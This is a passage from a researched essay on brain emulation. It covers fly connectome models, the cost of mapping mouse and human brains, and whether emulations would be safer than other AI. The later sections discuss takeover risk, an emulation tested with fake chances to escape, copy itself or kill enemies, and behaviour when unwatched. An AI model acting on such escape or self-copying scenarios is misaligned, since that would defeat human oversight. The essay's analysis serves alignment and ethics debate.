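Minnick's team also gave the model a learning rule much like Asis's. Before training, all 20 simulated flies walked to the odour, and after six training episodes that paired it with punishment, none did. But punishment without the odour had the same effect, because about two thirds of the neurons that encode smells were firing all the time. In real flies, only 5 to 10 percent of these neurons respond to an odour. Asis had a similar problem with a different map of the brain. When Minnick's team reduced one class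 of synapse to 15 percent of its original strength, the flies learned to avoid the odour only if it was paired with punishment.

This partly answers the challenge posed by the sphinx, because it shows that real wiring can matter in an untrained embodied model and that the size of the effect can be measured. It does not meet the harder test of copying something a living fly had learned, since all the training took place in software.

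### How much bigger is a mouse?

The table gives the main quantities, mostly from Zanichelli and colleagues. An exabyte is a million terabytes, and a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes. The memory figures are for simple model neurons, and the human figure comes from *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by Schons, the 2025 report's project lead.

| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
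| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Brain volume | 0.04 mm³ | about 440 mm³ | about 1.2 million mm³ |
| Largest volume imaged in enough detail to map synapses | Whole brain | 1 mm³ | 1 mm³ |
| Raw image data at 10 nm resolution | 80 terabytes | 1 exabyte | 2 to 2.8 zettabytes |
| Memory to run the model | Fits on one graphics chip | 1 to 2 terabytes | 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes |
| Cost of the map at $100 a neuron | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |

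The cubic millimetre of mouse brain is about 0.2 percent of the whole mouse brain, and the human sample is roughly a millionth of a human brain. Neither sample has been fully corrected. By January 2025 people had corrected about 1,700 output fibres in the mouse sample, which contains about 120,000 neurons. The first release of the human sample had 104 corrected cells out of about 16,000.

Running the models is the easier part. Schons estimates that a simple mouse model would need about 20 graphics chips and a human one about 20,000. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 chips at 1/120th of real speed. They had to extrapolate its wiring from a brain scan about a million times too coarse to show single cells, so the model isn't considered an emulation of a human brain.

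Storage looks manageable for a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that one compression method shrinks raw images by up to 128 times without harming the tracing of neurons. That would reduce the data for a mouse brain to about 8,000 terabytes, but a human brain would still need 16 to 22 exabytes.

Cost is a bigger obstacle. The figure of $100 a neuron comes from recent work on small animals, and the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 a neuron. Mammalian neurons are larger and branch more. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly but around 11,000 times the brain volume, so each neuron requires imaging and tracing roughly 20 times as much tissue. Correcting the software's tracing of one neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse. Schons estimates that this step alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron, which would come to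 $70 billion for a whole mouse brain. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report gave lower estimates of $7 billion to $21 billion for the corrections and $200 million to $300 million for the imaging.

At 40 hours a neuron, correcting a map of a mouse brain would take 2.8 billion hours, or about 1.4 million person-years. Google's PATHFINDER software reportedly cuts this work by a factor of about 80. If that held across the whole brain, about 17,500 person-years would remain, compared with 33 for the fly. The non-profit E11 Bio labels each neuron with its own combination of proteins so that software can tell neighbours apart. Schons thinks that with advances like these, a full mouse map could take about five years and $100 million. To map a human brain for $1 billion, the cost would have to fall to about one cent a neuron, one ten-thousandth of the current cost for small animals.

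Spending is still modest by comparison. The main US programme for mapping connections across whole brains began in 2023 with $150 million for 11 projects over five years. Changes in federal funding priorities in 2025 seem to have affected one of the largest projects. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (October 2026) described a smaller project involving Davi Bock, whose lab took the 21 million images used to map the fly connectome.

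Eon said in March 2026 that it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, The Decoder reported. On its home page at the time, Eon claimed to have scanned 1.35 mm³ of mouse brain and to be scanning one cubic millimetre a month, a rate it called "continuously accelerating". At a steady one cubic millimetre a month, scanning the whole brain would take about 37 years. Finishing the scan alone in two years would require an average rate about 18 times higher. Wissner-Gross told M2now's *Flies In The Machine* that the team was still gathering the wiring data and recordings it would need to attempt the emulation.

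### Problems that a bigger budget may not solve

Money and better machines could plausibly solve every problem in the table. It is harder to work out what a mapped neuron does, because a connectome does not show how strong each synapse is or how easily a cell fires. Shiu's team had surprising success treating all neurons as alike, and they could check their results in living flies.

A model of a mouse brain would be much harder to check against recordings of real neural activity. Tissue scatters light, so microscopes can pick out single active cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of the brain. The largest recordings cover about a million neurons, just over 1 percent of the mouse's total, at two images a second and with the animal's head held still. Recordings from freely moving mice cover about a thousand. No method has yet captured the individual spikes of 90 percent of the neurons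 in any animal, even a worm. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording at this level of detail to remain infeasible in mammals for the foreseeable future.

They propose to learn the relationship between structure and function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then apply it to mammals. Nobody knows how well this will work. Eon claimed on its home page to predict neural firing from anatomy with 70 percent accuracy, without saying in which animal or by what measure, and called the rest "a data problem, not a science problem". That may be true, but it assumes that the anatomy visible in the images contains the information needed to predict firing.

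Matching some recordings isn't enough either, because different combinations of settings can produce the same activity. In 2020 the Allen Institute published a model of part of the mouse visual cortex, with about 230,000 neurons and connections adjusted to reproduce measured firing. Researchers later compared the model with a different kind of electrical measurement, and it did not match until they changed the connection strengths and added feedback from elsewhere in the brain.

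Plasticity is likely to matter more in a mouse than in a fly. Mineault points out that fly brains are much alike and that their wiring drives their function, while learning drives much of the function of the mammalian cortex. If so, we can infer less about mice from the success of an untrained fly model than we might hope. Mice also differ in their wiring because they have had different experiences, so a map of one mouse's brain will not show which connections the species shares and which that mouse acquired.

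Neuromodulation raises a similar difficulty. Chemists have found between 500 and 850 peptides in the mouse brain, about half of them classical neuropeptides, but existing sensors can track only a few of these in a living animal. Newer microscopy can label about 20 proteins in the same piece of preserved tissue, which would help identify what signals a neuron can send and receive, but not when those signals are active.

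Most of these problems are unsolved in flies too, so scaling up the current method would scale up its gaps. This counts against Wissner-Gross's claim more than any of the figures for mice do. Schons recommends starting with a properly validated emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young zebrafish's, and thinks this could take three to eight years and about $100 million. If it worked, a first convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse emulation could take another ten years and the human one another 20 to 50.

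## Would emulated brains be safer than other advanced AI?

The argument that emulated brains would be safer is based on a comparison with de novo AI, which companies design and train from scratch. A copied person would start with human aims, and people have long experience of judging one another.

Supporters differ in how much they claim. Shiu said only that animal emulations might lead towards aligned AI, and the abstract of his talk does not explain how. Andregg, Eon's chief executive, went much further in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), writing that a good upload of a person would be "aligned, with your values, memories, relationships, and moral intuitions", and that it could be edited and run faster than real time to keep up with AI.

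The organisers of the 2023 workshop at the Foresight Institute were more cautious. They asked whether researchers could speed up emulation enough for aligned software minds to exist alongside unaligned AI. They wrote that this would work only if powerful AI was not too close, a concerted effort could speed emulation up a lot, and the faster pace did not create other dangers. In May 2024 the Foresight Institute brought 60 experts to Berkeley to discuss the idea again, along with cheaper "lo-fi" approaches that build on existing brain research and AI.

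The argument depends on four assumptions. A faithful copy must keep the values of the person it came from. It must still have those values after someone speeds up, copies or modifies it. It must arrive before powerful de novo AI, or soon enough afterwards to help. And the research that leads to it must not make other AI more dangerous.

### Would a copy keep human values?

If a person's values depend entirely on their brain, a perfect copy of that brain would have the same values. But any real copy will leave things out, and nobody knows which details affect a person's values.

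*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue that includes David Dalrymple, Anders Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart, includes an argument for leaving most of the chemistry out of a brain emulation. On this argument, people react too fast for chemicals to drift much further than across a synapse, so the fast part of thinking must be electrical and happen at membranes and synapses. Dalrymple thinks that a map of shapes and connections would still miss too much, because proteins in the membranes determine how each cell handles its signals. Dalrymple estimated a chance of about 70 percent that these proteins will be an obstacle, and about 30 percent that glial cells will be.

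Even if the argument is right about quick reactions, people also show their values over days and years, when they keep promises or come to regret things. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the related objection that a model of the brain's electrical behaviour alone might resemble a person for 30 seconds but not for ten minutes, because it could not form new concepts or long-term memories.

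One remedy is to fill the gaps with machine learning. If a team doesn't know how a certain type of neuron changes over a day, they could insert an adjustable component and train it until the whole model performs well. The post's author objects that this weakens the reason for copying a brain. Many different components could make the model competent, but far fewer would make it work like the person, and it is easier to train a model to be useful than to be human. The result might be a capable mind that starts out human and becomes less so as its artificial parts take over more of the learning. Training it to imitate the person would not solve this, just as training a language model on a diary does not produce an emulation of the writer.

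How much this matters depends on how large the gaps are. One commenter replies that researchers would work up from flies through mice to small primates, and would learn early which kinds of chemistry matter, because evolution has kept brains similar. That seems right about chemistry, but the approach helps less with moral values because researchers can't check those in a mouse.

The fly model supports part of this premise, because it shows that wiring can predict a good deal about how neurons respond. It does not test whether values or memories carry over, since it doesn't learn and nobody has tried to recover anything the original fly had learned. The nearest thing a fly has to values is probably its motivation, such as hunger or what it finds rewarding. The model is especially weak here, since it leaves out hunger and Asis could not use it to test learning from reward.

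### Speeding up, copying and editing

Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, doubted in *Superintelligence* (2014) that even a perfect copy of someone's motives would provide much safety, because people can be selfish and cruel. Even someone chosen for good character might behave unpredictably after a large boost in intelligence and a chance to take over the world. Bostrom also pointed out that we could know what an unmodified emulation can do without knowing how it will respond to changes meant to improve it. But he granted that an emulation would be more likely than an AI built from scratch to have recognisably human motives.

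The people copied might not be chosen for their good character, either. At Foresight's 2023 workshop, the economist Robin Hanson predicted that most emulations would be copies of the most productive humans, running much faster than people and working long hours for subsistence wages. Very unequal societies have rarely treated their weaker members well, and a commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* says enhancement would create great inequality between the most enhanced emulations and everyone else.

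The post's author accepts that an emulation might damage its own values by modifying itself, or be corrupted by power, but thinks that with safeguards the risk could be well worth taking, because he or she expects de novo AI to wipe out humanity by default. This comparison is fair because emulation only has to be safer than the alternative. But the evidence that people can be trusted comes from people who live at ordinary speed, have one body each, and can't edit their own minds. The more an emulation departs from those conditions, the less that evidence applies. Andregg wants emulations to keep up with AI, which would push them far from those conditions.

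One way to limit the drift is to run many copies that pass work to one another, resetting each after a short time. In the comments, the post's author guesses how long each copy would need to run to deal with the danger from AI. The author is very sceptical that 30 minutes would be enough, thinks five to ten hours is just about plausible, and thinks a month would probably be enough. A human version of the fly model, with no lasting changes in its synapses, would be at the short end of this range.

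The fly work includes a small example of how one edit can lead to another, though it doesn't test character under pressure. The change that let Asis's model tell odours apart left too little activity further along the smell pathway, so Asis had to make a second change there. Asis could see the problem because it is easy to measure whether two odours activate the same neurons, but nobody has a comparable measure for a person's values.

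### Would emulation come in time?

The case is weakest on timing. In late 2026, the most advanced embodied brain models are of flies, and Andregg acknowledges that Eon's model cannot form long-term memories. Meanwhile, AI companies already sell agents that can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Schons's optimistic schedule puts a human emulation in the late 2040s. Dalrymple described a plan that might produce one before 2040, but only with unlimited funding. Jacob Cannell, another speaker at the 2023 workshop, argued that to be economically viable, an emulation must also cost no more than an AI that can do the same work.

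Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, gives a reason to expect other advanced AI to arrive before emulation, even if emulation gets more money. Nobody can simulate every molecule in a brain, so researchers have to work out which details matter, which requires understanding how the brain works. Once they understand how it learns, somebody can build an AI on the same principles without copying any particular brain. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had already worried that work towards emulation would instead produce AI that borrowed parts of the brain's design its builders only partly understood, and that this might be more dangerous than either an emulation or a purely artificial design.

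The fly work gives some support to the roadmap's hope that copying a brain would take much less understanding than designing one, and some to Byrnes. Shiu's team reproduced much of the feeding circuit without first working out what each neuron was for, as the roadmap would predict. But Asis had to draw on what biologists already knew about the fly's sense of smell and mushroom body to add odour learning, which fits Byrnes's view.

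Byrnes sees one narrow way for emulation to come first, or nearly first. If complete maps of human brains already existed when scientists worked out how brains learn, emulation and brain-like AI might become possible at almost the same time. With secrecy and luck, only emulations might then exist for a few years. Byrnes lists several ways this could fail. For example, the natural way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip might be so different from the biological way that a person's memories would be lost in the transfer.

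In 2023 Byrnes thought it was "not crazy" to hope for a whole primate connectome in the 2020s and a human one in the 2030s. A software engineer from the Princeton lab that led the fly connectome replied that even a mouse connectome within about a decade was somewhat optimistic. The engineer cited early work on emulating the fly brain as an initial success, but still expected human-level AI to arrive well before human emulation. The costs of mapping a mouse brain suggest the engineer was closer to right.

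An emulation that came late might still be useful. One reviewer of Byrnes's post suggests that an AI could study an emulation to learn what humans value, even if the emulation ran too slowly for any other use. AI could also speed up emulation research. Dalrymple expects it to help first with analysing images and modelling neurons, and much later with building and maintaining the microscopes. Both ideas depend on the first powerful AI systems being safe enough to trust with the work.

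Governments could also make emulation come first by holding AI back. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a world in which AI causes catastrophes in the late 2030s and governments ban larger models. The pause lasts for decades, long enough for human emulation to arrive first, in about 2080.

Bostrom argued that even if emulations came first, the world would probably go on to develop de novo AI, so humanity would have to survive two transitions. Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to AI carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe and that the arrival of emulations carries a 10 percent risk. Developing emulations first is then safer only if the later move to AI carries a risk of less than one in three. Fast emulations could reduce that risk by doing alignment research, but their research could also bring de novo AI sooner.

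### Making other AI more dangerous

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* mainly argues that the harm would come before anyone succeeds in emulating a person. Some of the things a human emulation has to reproduce will be much easier than others, so researchers will spend years able to make partial brain emulations but unable to copy a person. AI developers could take the useful parts and train them further, without waiting for the parts that make people decent. The author thinks that solving anywhere between 5 and 95 percent of the problem would do harm, and that a typical project will end up in that range. A single secret project might avoid this in principle, but the author doubts that one could finish without leaks.

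People in the field openly hope for such by-products. Shiu lists advancing AI as a benefit of emulating animals, and Andregg hopes to discover "intelligence algorithms that evolution invented". According to Core Memory's *The Next Step Toward Understanding The Nature Of Intelligence* (2025), the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung founded a company, Memazing, to turn maps of animal brains into a new kind of computer intelligence. This shows demand for transferring ideas from brains to AI, but not that the transfer will work. The post's author concedes that neuroscience does not seem to have contributed much to AI so far.

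In February 2026, Jin, Zhu and colleagues tested whether a fly's wiring can help an artificial controller (*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*). They turned the connectome into a neural network that moves a simulated fly's body. Each neuron holds 32 numbers instead of a voltage and passes them along the real connections. The team first trained the network to imitate an existing walking controller, then improved it with reinforcement learning. They gave three other networks the same training and compared how far the fly's orientation strayed from its target under each network.

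| Network | Error walking straight at 2 cm/s | Error in a sharp turn at 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fly connectome | 5.0° | 8.3° |
| Connectome with shuffled connections | 7.8° | 13.6° |
| Ordinary layered network | 6.8° | 13.9° |
| Random network | 12.1° | 125.4° |

The connectome-based network outperformed the others in every condition and learned faster, even though the ordinary network had more adjustable parameters. It still outperformed them when the team removed the information about synapse numbers and signs, so the pattern of connections probably provides most of the advantage. But it needed more memory and more computing time per step. The walking controller it learned to imitate was an ordinary network with the same layer sizes as the one it outperformed, so ordinary networks can do the task. The result may partly reflect how well each design suited this particular training.

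The walking network built by Jin and colleagues is a real but harmless by-product of brain mapping. It also shows how machine learning can fill gaps in a brain map. The team gave every neuron adjustable settings, to stand in for properties such as how easily it fires, and trained those settings to produce good walking. The network walks well, but because nobody measured those settings in a fly, its success is weaker evidence about how a fly's brain works than the success of Shiu's untrained model.

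Byrnes argues that mapping brains helps alignment more than it helps AI capabilities. On this view, the cortex and a few other regions run large, fairly uniform learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits for innate drives, including social ones. A map of the cortex mostly shows what an animal has already learned, but reveals little about how it learned, which is what AI developers would want to know. A map of the specialised circuits would reveal much more about how each one works. If researchers understood the circuits behind compassion, they might be able to give an AI something similar. Marblestone and Payne make a similar case in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, and point out that the cubic-millimetre samples mapped so far leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour.

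The two sides disagree less than they appear to. In the comments on the net-harm post, a defender of brain mapping agrees that a project aiming at a full human emulation would probably do harm, and defends only the mapping. The post's author is much less sure that mapping alone is dangerous, but notes that an emulation project would map the cortex as well and would go beyond mapping. They also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The author mainly wants to delay powerful AI and doubts that anyone will solve alignment soon. The defender thinks a long delay is unlikely, and would accept a small risk of speeding AI up for a good chance of learning something important about alignment.

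The post allows for other exceptions too. A model of the brain's electrical activity that cannot learn might be both useful and fairly easy to make. Other companies might discover the brain's learning algorithms first, in which case an emulation project would add little to the danger. Or partial emulations might be harder for AI developers to exploit than the author expects.

The 2024 fly model is an example of the safer kind of brain-emulation research. It was built from a map of the fly's brain, contains no learning algorithm and gave AI developers no obvious new method. The work that has to come next would be riskier, because emulating a mammal means finding out how its neurons change as it learns.

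### Could aligning an emulation wrong it?

A copy faithful enough to keep a person's values may also be able to suffer. Long (2023), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Strategy @ WBE Workshop 2023*, calls emulations an "easy case" for AI welfare because they would be so similar to humans that we could regard them as conscious and deserving of moral consideration. Andregg takes even the fly's possible experience seriously and says Eon is working to give the fly a rich environment.

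Bradley and Saad argue that the usual methods for making AI safe could then become serious wrongs. They describe a fictional emulation called Emma, which a company builds from scans of thousands of volunteers. To test her values, the company tricks her into believing she has escaped and offers her fake chances to copy herself or kill her enemies. When she chooses badly, the company erases her memory and adjusts her brain. It makes her feel fear or stress when she has unwanted thoughts, until she stops having them. It also resets her often to keep her rested and productive.

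Bradley and Saad identify ten such wrongs, including systematic deception, brainwashing and the infliction of suffering. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such minds until someone resolves these problems, though they don't claim that an ethical method is impossible. Their argument also covers any future de novo AI that merits moral consideration. People can reasonably doubt that a language model has experiences, but they would have much less reason to doubt that a working copy of a human brain does.

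Emma is an extreme case because she begins as an incoherent average of many people, and the company has to shape her values over millions of subjective years. A faithful copy of one willing volunteer might not need this. But its makers would first have to check whether the copy was faithful, including how it behaved when it thought nobody was watching, which would be hard to test without deceiving it.
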